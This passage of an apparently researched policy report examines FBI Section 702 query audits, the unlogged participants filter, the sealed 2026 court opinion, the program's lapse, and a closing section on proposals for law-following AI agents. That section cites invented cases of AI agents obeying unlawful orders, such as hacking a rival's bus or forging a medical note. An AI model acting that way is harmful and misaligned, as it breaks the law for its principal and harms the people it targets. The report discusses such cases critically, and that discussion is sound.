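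The auditors also worked from an incomplete record for most of the first year after RISAA. The FBI has two systems for searching this data, and the inspector general found that the auditors did not receive logs from the second until March 2025.

### What the compliance rates count

The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives one compliance rate for the FBI, and the official reviews give several others, which sound similar but measure different things.

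| Rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6 percent | U.S.-person queries that followed all the rules, April 2024 to April 2025 | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| 99.3 percent | The same queries, judged only on the query standard | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| 99.1 percent | Queries that met the standard in a sample from 17 field divisions | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, citing a March 2025 court opinion |
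| 98.9 percent | U.S.-person queries that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed, as published in March 2026 | *Section 702 By the Numbers* |

The first compliance rate comes from 127 violations in 9,089 queries, a violation rate of 1.4 percent. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports 98.66 percent compliance, which would mean about 122 violations. The difference is trivial, but the data don't support a second decimal place.

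The violations themselves are more informative than the rate. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives enough detail to sort all 127:

- In 37 queries, the user made a typing error.
- In 13, the user left out an approved limit or searched too broadly.
- In 18, the user lacked the facts to justify the search.
- The other 59 met the query standard but broke another rule, usually the one requiring approval in advance.

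An agent who mistypes an address violates the query standard because she has facts about the address she meant to type and none about the one she searched for. The search could bring up a stranger's email, but the mistake doesn't suggest that she misunderstands the law.

The 18 unjustified queries, about one in 500, most resemble the FBI's old searches for homicide victims and campaign donors. In most of them, the user could not connect the search term to the subject of an investigation, or the subject to a foreign power. Among correctly labeled queries, such unjustified searches, the FBI's worst problem in 2020 and 2021, have nearly disappeared.

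The newer figure of 98.9 percent is weak evidence of further progress. In a set of 9,089 queries, the increase from 98.6 percent is about 27 queries, fewer than the typing errors in the first year. Missing approvals had already become less common within that year, as 23 of the 49 queries without an attorney's approval came in the first two months of the new rule.

### Americans labeled as foreigners

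The full audit covers only the queries that FBI staff label as U.S.-person queries. Justice Department lawyers check samples of the rest, and some of the sampled queries turn out to involve Americans.

In one review, the lawyers took a random sample of 498 supposedly foreign queries from across the FBI and found two about Americans. In another, they examined 10,667 such queries from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, covering 60 to 90 days at each, and found 64 about Americans. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 57 of those 64 also lacked the required approval. Across both reviews, 66 of 11,165 queries were mislabeled, or 0.6 percent.

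Even an error rate of 0.6 percent can produce many mislabeled queries, because the FBI runs many more searches for foreigners than for Americans. If those 60 to 90 days were typical, the 19 offices, which are only part of the FBI, would mislabel roughly 260 to 390 queries a year, two to three times the number of violations in the full audit. This estimate is rough, and one user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 errors. Without that user, the estimate falls to about 110 to 160 a year.

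The lawyers may not sample a particular office for years. They plan to review the four largest field offices every other year and the others every three or four years, but they have said that staffing may change this schedule. Most mislabeling seems to be accidental, but one employee labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification. The audit also cannot cover searches that the software never logged, as happened with one of the FBI's filters.

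### A bad batch and a confused analyst

Counting rules can change an error rate as much as people's behavior can. Two bad phone numbers in a batch of 50 make all 50 queries noncompliant. Adding such a batch to the first year's audit would give:

- If reviewers counted only the two bad numbers, 129 violations in 9,139 queries, or 1.41 percent.
- If they counted all 50, 177 violations in 9,139 queries, or 1.94 percent.

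A batch the size of the 19,000-name donor search would have pushed the rate to about 68 percent. The FBI's old error rates therefore depended heavily on whether the period under review included a large batch of improper queries.

The rate can also depend on one person. Between December 2023 and May 2024, reviewers found an overall error rate of 5.29 percent in the FBI's queries. Most of the errors came from an analyst who had misunderstood the rules, and without them the rate would have been 1.61 percent. The analyst was therefore responsible for about 70 percent of the errors:

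- 5.29 − 1.61 = 3.68 percentage points.
- 3.68 ÷ 5.29 = 0.70.

The lower figure measures how well everyone else followed the rules, but it would be a mistake to use it as the FBI's error rate, because the controls are supposed to catch people like this analyst. Errors were also clustered in the review of 10,667 supposedly foreign queries, where one user caused 43 of the 149 violations by searching for junk mail to mark it as irrelevant. The court has since approved an exception for such searches.

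If the FBI gave every office the same AI agent, a misunderstanding like the analyst's could affect all of the bureau's searches at once. The misunderstanding might be easier to spot because it would appear everywhere, but only if the agent's auditors did not share it.

### Why the FBI searches less

The FBI now runs far fewer U.S.-person queries than it did before RISAA. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives these totals for the four agencies that can search unminimized data:

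| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and NCTC combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,775 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's annual totals run from December to November and count each search term once, however often staff used it. That is how the audit could cover 9,089 queries when neither annual total is that high. Nextgov/FCW reported the latest rise from a letter the FBI sent to Congress on March 11, 2026, but mistakenly described the last two totals as single-month figures. The latest total is about 34 percent higher than the previous one, a rise that Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* calls slight, but it is still only 6 percent of the 2022 figure.

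Fewer threats are unlikely to explain the FBI's drop in 2024. The other three agencies roughly doubled their use of American search terms that year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed most of the increase to the NSA's work on terrorist threats to the United States and cyber threats to its infrastructure, and the FBI works on both kinds of threat.

Most of the drop came too early for the attorney-approval rule to have caused it. The FBI's 2024 count began on December 1, 2023, and the rule took effect on April 20, 2024. Even if staff had run all 5,518 queries before the rule took effect, their annual rate would have been about 14,300, a quarter of the 2023 total. Searching had therefore already fallen by about three-quarters or more.

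The penalties of June 2023 and the changes of that September are more likely causes of the drop. The decline in batch queries probably explains part of it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted 62 approved batches from December 2022 through November 2023 and 13 in the following year. Nearly all of the 62 date from when only batches of 100 or more queries needed approval, so together they contained at least 6,000 queries and perhaps far more.

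Officials at the FBI and the Justice Department worry that staff now avoid searches they should run. They blame the forms, the repeated questions from auditors and the fear of punishment, which some employees call "FISA jail". Many searches find nothing, so an agent may decide a search isn't worth the work. None of the users the inspector general interviewed said they were reluctant to search, but several had heard that colleagues were.

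The fear of punishment seems out of proportion to the risk. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under its penalty rules and found six employees negligent. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. But some employees waited months for a decision, which is unpleasant even for those eventually cleared. FBI attorneys have since set up a faster process for typing errors.

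The paperwork probably prevents both needless and useful queries. An agent with a strong lead has more reason to fill in the form than one who is just curious, so the paperwork should discourage weak queries more. However, agents often cannot know whether a query will be useful until they run it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board welcomes the drop in unnecessary queries but warns that the FBI could miss links between foreign actors and people already in the United States.

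A more troubling possibility is that some agents now read through Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. Justice Department officials told the Board that they had anecdotal evidence of FBI staff doing this. The Board is concerned that the practice could be very inefficient, but it could also be worse for privacy. An agent who wants the Ohio supplier's emails could scroll through the missile engineer's whole mailbox instead of searching for the supplier's address. The agent would read many other people's messages along the way, and would avoid the attorney's approval and the audit by not running a query.

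In April 2024 the surveillance court said that the drop in queries "alone indicates" that the FBI's searches had become less intrusive. This is true of queries, but Americans' overall gain in privacy depends on how often agents read communications by hand instead of running queries, and nobody has published a measure of that.

Part of the increase in 2025 may have come from searches for court cases, which are exempt from the ban on crime-only queries. The FBI ran 114 of these searches in 2024 and 1,081 using Americans' identifiers in 2025, and said it had to search for more material for the defense that year. The extra 967 could account for up to about half of the overall rise of 1,895, but the true share may be lower because the 1,081 includes repeated searches.

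### More searches on sensitive subjects

FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the likely reasons were "significant operational need" and greater familiarity with the rules. The FBI had not formally studied the increase and could not supply figures for earlier years, so we can't tell whether 839 is high by past standards.

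The count also depends on what the FBI calls sensitive. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that users marked 1,075 queries as sensitive between April 2024 and April 2025, more than the 2024 and 2025 totals combined. Its figure includes repeated queries and queries marked under a broader FBI policy that covers any sensitive matter headquarters should know about.

In that year the Justice Department found no sensitive query that failed the query standard, but nine lacked a required approval. The finding on the query standard is reassuring about the searches' legal basis, but it does not explain why their number nearly quadrupled. Even a lawful search about a journalist can deserve public attention.

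### Checking searches as they happen

Even a weekly audit comes too late to stop an agent from reading a message. In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the FBI explore automated review and machine learning to supplement its manual audits. In RISAA, Congress then ordered a study of technology that would let the FBI monitor compliance in near real time. The Director of National Intelligence had to consider the cost of each option and whether the FBI could put it in place within a year. The joint study is dated May 2025, and the Director sent it to the congressional committees that July.

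A one-year deadline looks unrealistic given the condition of the FBI's main search system, which staff described to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General as "antiquated", "clunky" and "brittle". Its age has kept the FBI from adding technology that could improve compliance. The system cannot incorporate the approval forms or a practice area where new agents could learn to write queries without using real data. The FBI plans to replace it but has no firm date, and moving such sensitive data safely will take a lot of money and staff.

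Meanwhile, the FBI's auditors have had a contractor build tools that work alongside the old system. One is a set of dashboards that show FBI attorneys and managers recent searches in near-real time. Another, the Query Assistant, was due to launch in August 2025. It works like this:

1. The user enters a proposed search, its purpose and the facts that justify it.
2. The tool looks for signs that the term belongs to an American, such as a US phone number or Social Security number, and asks the user to confirm the label if it seems wrong.
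3. It compares the search with past violations that the government has reported to the court.
4. It rates the risk of a violation as low, medium or high and explains why, with links to the rules.

The developers were also working on detecting typing errors and considering machine learning to help users write justifications.

The Query Assistant comes closer to applying the query standard than any of the FBI's older controls, but it only gives advice. It does not run the search, so an agent could get a good score and then mistype the address in the real system. The score also depends on the facts the agent enters. One witness doubted the accuracy of the scores and worried that users would trust them too much. An agent might abandon a proper search because the tool rated it high risk, when she only needed to explain her reasons better. Requiring everyone to use the tool might discourage searching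 even more.

Software that helps agents write their justifications could also weaken the audit, because reviewers would find it harder to judge whether the agent understood the standard.

### The auditors and the watchdogs

The FBI's audit team has seven auditors, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had earlier found six people on the team, three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. Some candidates were awaiting background checks when the administration froze civilian hiring in January 2025. The contract that supplies half the team was due to end in 2026, and the team has no lawyer of its own.

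The audit office has also lost standing within the FBI. The Attorney General's 2020 order gave it its own assistant director. In March 2025 the FBI told the staff that it would move their office into the Inspection Division and eliminate the assistant director's job. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The Board reports that the office's work and staffing have not changed, but the inspector general thought it was too early to judge the effect of the reorganization.

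RISAA's requirement for the Justice Department to audit every U.S.-person query was due to expire by April 20, 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the department's lawyers keep auditing after that date, because the FBI's team lacked the staff and legal expertise to replace them. The FBI replied in September 2025 that it would keep working with the lawyers to review all these queries. The inspector general also wanted the FBI's auditors to stop duplicating the lawyers' work. This seems sensible, since the auditors could spend the time on searches labeled as foreign, which nobody reviews in full.

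The FBI rejected a simpler recommendation, to keep a record of sensitive searches that its Deputy Director refuses to approve. It said a new tracking method would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. Records of refusals would help show whether the FBI treats similar requests alike, so its objection is hard to accept.

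The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has weakened too. It had a quorum in December 2024, when it approved work on its latest review, but not in April 2026, when its staff published the results. An October 2024 policy allowed the staff to publish without a Board vote. The Board had split in 2023, and a vote would have shown whether a full board agreed with the staff's favorable conclusions.

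The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed that the FBI no longer seemed to be running improper searches on a wide scale, but it would not say that the problems were "entirely in the past". It had only one year of results since RISAA. The FBI's history is also a reason for caution. Overseers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches for several years after Congress created Section 702 in 2008, and they began to find large numbers of violations only around 2016.

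## 2024 to 2026: filters that ran queries without recording them

The Justice Department can audit only the queries that the FBI's software records. For about ten years, one of the bureau's main systems for FISA data had a function called the participants filter that ran queries without recording them.

### How the filter worked

Suppose an FBI agent with an open case on the missile engineer searches Section 702 data for his email address. The search meets the query standard, and because he is a foreigner abroad, she doesn't need prior approval. It returns 500 messages. She then opens a list of the people who exchanged those messages with him, which shows how often each appears. She selects the supplier in Ohio and sees the supplier's 12 messages.

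If she had typed the supplier's address into the search box and limited the search to the engineer's case, she should have gotten the same 12 messages. But she would first have had to write down her reasons and get approval from an attorney or supervisor, and the system would have logged the search for the auditors. The filter required neither step and kept no record that she had picked the supplier.

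An agent could also start from a case instead of a person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described users choosing an FBI case number or a targeted account from a menu or search bar, then picking participants whose messages they wanted to review. If the case covered a purchasing network, the list of participants could presumably include every American who had written to any target in the network.

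The filter dates from 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress did not define a query in the statute, or require agencies to record Americans' search terms, until 2018. The FBI later introduced written reasons and attorney approvals for the searches it already recognized as queries. It did not count using the filter as a query, so agents could use it without these controls throughout the reforms of 2021 to 2024.

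### Ten years to notice, six months to decide

Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024 while reviewing an FBI field office. Their reviews depend heavily on query logs, which is probably why they had not noticed it sooner. The surveillance court heard about it within weeks, much faster than it had about the NSA's banned queries in 2016. In September 2024 the judge ordered the government to report whether the filter ran queries and, if so, whether those queries had followed the rules.

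The department answered the first part on February 7, 2025. When a user picked a participant, the system ran a new query of unminimized data with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the results the user already had.

The department told the FBI to switch the filter off. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, citing correspondence with the department, reports that the FBI did so later in February. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's reporting, puts the change in March. The later date may come from a March 10 letter that the court cited when it noted that the FBI had switched off the filter.

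The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that the system records each use as a query and shows the usual prompts. The Justice Department judged that the new version complied with the procedures, and the FBI turned it back on later in 2025. The department informed the court, as the FBI had promised to do if it revived the tool.

The department could not answer the second part of the judge's question because it had no historical data on the filter. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff concluded that nobody can now count how often the FBI used it. The department investigated and found no sign that anyone had used the filter for improper searches about Americans, searches on sensitive subjects or searches solely for evidence of a crime. This finding is weak reassurance because the system had not recorded whose messages agents picked.

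### When does narrowing the results become a new query?

The Justice Department's answer depended on how the FBI had built its system. Two filters could look identical to the agent and leave the same 12 messages to read. One might search the database again for the supplier's address, while the other might hide 488 of the 500 messages already loaded on the agent's screen. On the department's reasoning, the first runs a query and the second may only be sorting.

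Engineers can apply this test by checking what the software does, and it fits the ordinary meaning of a query as the use of a term to retrieve stored information. But it makes the supplier's privacy depend on a design choice she knows nothing about. It might also let an agency avoid the rules by loading a large set of messages and then searching within them.

A different test would depend on what the agent is doing. In March 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court gave two reasons why the rules for U.S.-person queries are especially important. Such queries usually serve an interest in "a particular U.S. person" who was never a target, and they intrude further on that person's privacy after collection. Both reasons apply to the supplier as soon as the agent picks her name from the list, however the software finds her messages.

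The main objection to this second test is that the agent can lawfully read all 500 messages. If she needs permission to isolate 12 of them, she might read the other 488 as well, which would be worse for everybody who wrote to the engineer. The test's limits are also unclear, since sorting an inbox by sender also groups one person's messages. A workable rule would probably cover picking out an identified American's messages but not sorting by date or size.

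The two tests matter less if the first query's justification also covers the second. The Justice Department told its inspector general that if the original query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" uses of the filter probably met the query standard too, because they were narrower.

That is only partly convincing. A narrower search is better designed, but the agent also needs specific facts showing that the search is likely to find foreign intelligence, and those facts may apply only to the larger set of messages. The engineer's 500 messages very probably contain something about missile parts. If 12 of them are from a cousin in Chicago and discuss a family wedding, selecting the cousin's messages retrieves nothing useful. The law is also stricter about Americans. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to the country's ability to protect itself against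 a threat such as weapons proliferation, but information about an American must be necessary to that ability, so a good reason to search for the engineer may not justify singling out his cousin.

The choice of test would matter even more for an AI agent. It could read all 500 messages in seconds and then answer any number of questions about the supplier without going back to the database. Under the first test, it would have run one query, about a foreigner. Under the second, each question about the supplier might need its own approval and log entry. An agent built to follow the law could not tell from the query standard alone which test applied.

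### Other searches that ran automatically

In its March 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court questioned the status of the FBI's standing alerts as well as the participants filter. The alerts automatically marked stored items and may have run queries in the process.

One alert marked items that seemed to be empty, to help staff manage their work. Some were emails with an empty body but information in the header, and others were chats that the system misread after companies changed their formats. The FBI's deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person, and so keep it longer than the rules allowed. The FBI had switched this alert off by October 22, 2024, but it cannot tell which markings came from alerts and which from people. The court thought the harm was probably small because the items contained so little.

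In November 2020, a separate coding error in a software update stopped an FBI system from automatically deleting emails and chats that had no attachments. As a result, the FBI improperly kept 72,391,011 items, some collected under Section 702 and some under other parts of FISA.

The NSA had a similar problem with searches that nobody had checked individually. One of its systems let analysts search Section 702 data for identifiers that the agency was already collecting on under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much of its surveillance abroad. Analysts did not have to confirm that each search met the query standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so an identifier that was a valid target under the order could be an invalid search term under FISA.

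When the court asked about suspending the automated searches, the government said this would significantly degrade the NSA's reporting. In December 2024 it declared the searches compliant, saying that in practice executive branch policies kept the NSA's targets within FISA's narrower definition. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this and ordered the government to explain how the policies ensured that each search met all three parts of the standard.

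### The sealed opinion of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved another year of Section 702 collection in an opinion that remains secret. The public knows about it from a few statements by members of Congress and from much more specific press reports.

Lawmakers' statements establish that the court found serious problems. On April 15, Senator Ron Wyden, the longest-serving member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues of "major compliance problems" and said the administration was considering an appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, posted the next day that he had viewed an opinion raising serious concerns about how the FBI was carrying out Section 702. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and Democratic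 vice chairman, Mark Warner, jointly asked the administration to publish the ruling by May 15.

The problems are known only from press reports. IBTimes UK relays a *New York Times* report that the court found that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild its search filters. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability*, which summarizes the same newspaper's reporting, cites a person familiar with the matter and names the FBI, the CIA and the NSA as the agencies affected. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* describes filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires.

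These reports are consistent with each other and with what the court published about the FBI's filter in 2025, but they may rely on the same few people. If they are accurate, the court seems to have adopted something closer to the second test, under which isolating an American's messages is enough to count as a query. That could make many more tools subject to the query rules, which may be why the government objected.

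The reports don't make clear whether the court was dissatisfied with the FBI's rebuilt filter, other filters, or both. If it was dissatisfied with the rebuilt filter, the Justice Department had approved a repair that the court found inadequate. If the problem was with similar tools at the CIA and NSA, those agencies may have kept using them for a year after the department had ruled that the FBI's version ran queries. Mediafax describes the 2026 ruling as dealing with broader problems than the earlier episode, which is slight evidence that the CIA and NSA tools were at issue.

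The *New York Times* also reported in April that the Justice Department was appealing. No outcome is public, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies must change their filters during the appeal. When the government appealed the 2018 ruling on the FBI's query rules, the old practices stayed in place for months.

### The missed deadline

Federal law gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General 180 days to declassify the opinion or publish an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. They had met a similar deadline the year before, when the government cleared the March 2025 opinion for release after 178 days. The public learned from that release what the court thought of the participants filter.

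The government missed the 2026 deadline for releasing the opinion, which was September 13. In July, Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he expected the government to meet it. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta 2026) drew attention to the delay on September 24. The change of Director of National Intelligence may have slowed the review. Tulsi Gabbard resigned from the post in May, and the Senate did not confirm her successor, Jay Clayton, until July 28, though he still had more than six weeks before the deadline.

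On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Clayton and Blanche that the opinion documented "serious abuses". They demanded its release and asked for a written explanation by November 6, including the names of the officials responsible. They suspected that the administration wanted Congress to renew Section 702 before anyone could read the opinion. IBTimes UK reports that the White House, the Justice Department and Clayton's office did not respond to WIRED's questions.

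EPIC had requested the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act. It received no response and sued Clayton's office in federal district court in Washington on November 24. The opinion was still unpublished on December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a review of public sources. By then it was 82 days late.

The senators cannot prove a motive, but the administration has been far more willing to publish favorable information than unfavorable information. Eight days after the ruling, it issued a fact sheet reporting 98.9 percent compliance by the FBI. WIRED checked seven fact sheets from that month and found none that mentioned the court's findings.

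### Were the missing queries harmful?

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the FBI's filter probably posed minimal risks to privacy because, except in rare cases, it showed agents only messages that their first query had already returned. The staff published this view on April 2, 2026, about two weeks after the sealed ruling, but analyzed only procedures that the court had approved in 2025. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post by a supporter of renewal, says the staff demystified the debate over the filter.

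Critics are more concerned that the missing records weaken oversight. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, republished by Homeland Security News Wire, Laperruque (2026) points out that when agencies do not log a search as a query, nobody audits it and it does not appear in the annual totals. FBI Director Kash Patel had told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's queries were compliant and that it now audited all of them twice.

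Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. In the first year after RISAA, reviewers found 127 violations in 9,089 recorded U.S.-person queries, or 1.4 percent. The old filter was available for most of that year. Almost any use of it to pick out an American would have broken the rule on prior approval, since the software did not ask for one. Adding those uses to the audit would give:

- With 100 uses, 227 violations in 9,189 queries, or 2.5 percent.
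- With 1,000 uses, 1,127 violations in 10,089 queries, or 11.2 percent.

Nobody knows whether the real number was closer to ten or ten thousand, so the published rate is accurate for recorded queries but may be badly wrong once unrecorded queries are included.

The staff and the critics are partly measuring different things. The department may be right that agents had decent reasons for most of their uses of the filter, but most uses about Americans after April 2024 would have broken at least one rule. The staff's argument is also weaker on privacy than it first appears. Few people would read all 500 of the engineer's messages closely, so the supplier's best protection may have been that nobody was looking for her. The filter removed that protection, even though it gave the agent access to no new messages.

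Laperruque goes further and accuses the government of covering up misuse, though he acknowledges that few details of the 2026 ruling are available. The evidence so far does not establish deliberate misuse. The FBI built its filter years before the rules existed, and agents who used it may well have thought they were only sorting. The government could settle much of the dispute by publishing the court's opinion.

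The rebuilt filter also makes the annual totals harder to compare. The FBI now counts each use of the filter individually, so its 2025 total may include searches that it would have missed in 2024. Some of the 2025 increase in U.S.-person queries could therefore come from better counting.

### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12, 2026. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House had voted 235 to 191 on April 29 to renew it until April 2029. The bill would have added criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules and required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every FBI search for an American's information each month. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

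The House then rejected a short extension 198 to 218 on June 11. Democrats had refused to support one while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to President Trump, was acting Director of National Intelligence. Members of both parties also wanted the government to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages.

Collection has continued under the court's March 2026 approval, which the Brennan Center calculates will last until March 17, 2027. The secret opinion is therefore part of the program's current legal basis.

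Companies must still hand over data during the lapse. WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies that refuse could be fined $250,000 a day. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected the surveillance court to reject any challenge quickly, because it must decide within 30 days and has reviewed the statute before. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, agreed that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily remove.

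So far Goitein and Gerstell seem to have been right about the scale of the danger. In November, Clayton told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, though he worried that companies might still refuse to cooperate. He, the Attorney General and the CIA Director have asked Congress to restore the law. They wanted action by December 9, according to Locke Step's commentary *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*.

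The timing of Section 702's renewal matters more now that the November elections have given Democrats control of both chambers from January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Warner, want to renew it before then. Himes has warned the administration that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden wants major reforms first and says he has never felt so close to getting them.

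Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose this in a letter of November 12, because it would let Congress extend the program without a proper debate on requiring a warrant (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). Congress would probably also vote before the public had seen the March ruling. Members can read the ruling in secret, as Massie did, but they cannot tell constituents what the court found.

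On November 18 it was still unclear whether the defense bill would include Section 702. According to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, negotiators had not finished the bill by December 2, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill.

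## 2025 to 2026: the argument for law-following intelligence agents, tested on the record

Congress and the courts wrote the controls on Section 702 searches with human analysts in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a rule for AI agents that might replace those analysts: before an agency puts one in a sensitive job, someone should have to show that it will refuse to break the law.

Their argument draws on constitutional law, the law of employers and their agents, and invented cases, not on the Section 702 record. In one case, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The comparison with surveillance failures below is this report's own. It tests only part of what they claim, because hardly anyone in the Section 702 record seems to have given an order they knew was illegal.

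### Why start with government

Human officials who break the law can face personal consequences. Prosecutors can charge officers who willfully violate people's constitutional rights, and victims can sometimes sue. The threat of a lawsuit is limited, though, because the Supreme Court has sharply restricted suits against federal officers, immunity rules block many others, and governments often pay the damages when an officer loses.

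An AI agent would not fear prison or a lawsuit. If its designers made it only loyal, its only reason to obey the law would be to keep its boss out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this "AI henchman" to the "bad man" imagined by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who cares about the law only because of the consequences he could face for breaking it.

They use a prison example to show what changes when an AI agent replaces a human official. A warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the statute covers only a "person", the medical staff believed the forged note, and the state itself is immune.

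Lawsuits are an even weaker check on secret surveillance, because the Ohio supplier would probably never learn that anyone had searched for her. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), more than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 and debated how well liability would restrain private companies' AI agents. Few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees.

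The other half of the argument is about employees who refuse unlawful orders. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the limits of that right are unclear. Replacing these people with obedient software would remove that protection.

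The Section 702 record contains little evidence of such refusals. Justice Department lawyers learned of the NSA's alert list at a briefing, the agency's inspector general found the banned upstream queries, and Justice Department reviewers objected to the FBI's searches for homicide victims. The closest example is the FBI's Deputy Director, who turned down several sensitive searches, but his subordinates had requested them.

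This does not refute the argument, because a refusal prevents the violation and a court may never have anything to describe. But the record therefore provides little evidence about the danger that worries O'Keefe and colleagues most, a government that sets out to abuse its power. It is a much better test of whether an agent would prevent mistakes.

They would keep AI henchmen out of government by borrowing from its hiring rules. The FBI generally does not employ people with felony convictions, and felons usually cannot get a security clearance. An AI agent would likewise need a minimum score on a test of law-following before an agency could deploy it. They are skeptical of banning government AI agents altogether, because agents could improve public services, the government may need trusted AI systems to oversee untrusted ones, and foreign rivals might adopt AI agents anyway.

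### Reading the law instead of coding it

Earlier legal scholars often doubted that software could follow the law, because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite as an example, wrote that programmers of autonomous weapons would have to encode every applicable rule of the law of armed conflict, because no human would step in between the machine's decision and the attack. Language models can instead read the law as written, look up changes to it and ask a lawyer about hard cases.

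The query standard is a good example of a rule that is hard to code. A programmer can easily block any search that lacks an approval date, but it is much harder to write code that recognizes the specific facts that make a search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, because those facts differ from case to case.

The evidence that models can do this has improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues relied partly on results for GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time on the LegalBench benchmark. Models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time, but that weakness matters less inside an agency, which can give the agent the text of the rules. Lawfare reports that by late 2025 GPT-5 was scoring almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5, and another OpenAI model had earned several A+ grades on law school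 exams.

Right answers are harder to define for a test of the query standard. In the audit that led to the 278,000 figure, the FBI's auditors and the Justice Department must have disagreed about at least about 100 of the 2,159 queries, or roughly 5 percent. An agent that matched the FBI's answers perfectly could therefore score at most about 95 percent against the Justice Department's.

The query standard also depends on what the analyst intends, and people disagree about whether software can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest practical substitutes. A court could treat any information given to the agent during a task as something the agent knows, and infer the agent's purpose from its instructions. The court could also look at the agent's written reasoning, though O'Keefe and colleagues caution that this may not show how the agent reached its decision. For most searches, the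 instructions should make the purpose clear, as when an analyst asks for damaging information about a possible informant.

If the law treated an AI agent's knowledge as the NSA's own, as they suggest, the agency would have a reason to prefer a less capable filter. In 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court upheld the NSA's targeting procedures because its upstream devices could not recognize domestic messages when they captured them. An AI agent might work out from the text of an email that both correspondents were in Ohio, and the NSA would then lose that defense.

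### Would an agent have prevented the failures?

In 2009 no single person at the NSA fully understood how its telephone-records system worked. An AI agent with access to both the court's orders and the databases could have compared the alert list with the approved numbers and found, probably within minutes, that 89 percent of the entries lacked approval. The government took more than two and a half years to report this.

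But an agent that only ran searches for analysts would have had no reason to make the comparison and would have relied on the same wrong description of the system as everyone else. It could have found the error only if someone had assigned it to inspect the system and given it broad access to legal files, code and data. Intelligence agencies usually divide up such access so that one disloyal employee or one stolen password cannot expose everything.

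The FBI's old default setting is an easier case. An AI agent would have excluded Section 702 data whenever the rules required it, even on busy days. But the FBI got much of the same benefit in 2021 by changing the setting, which didn't require an AI agent.

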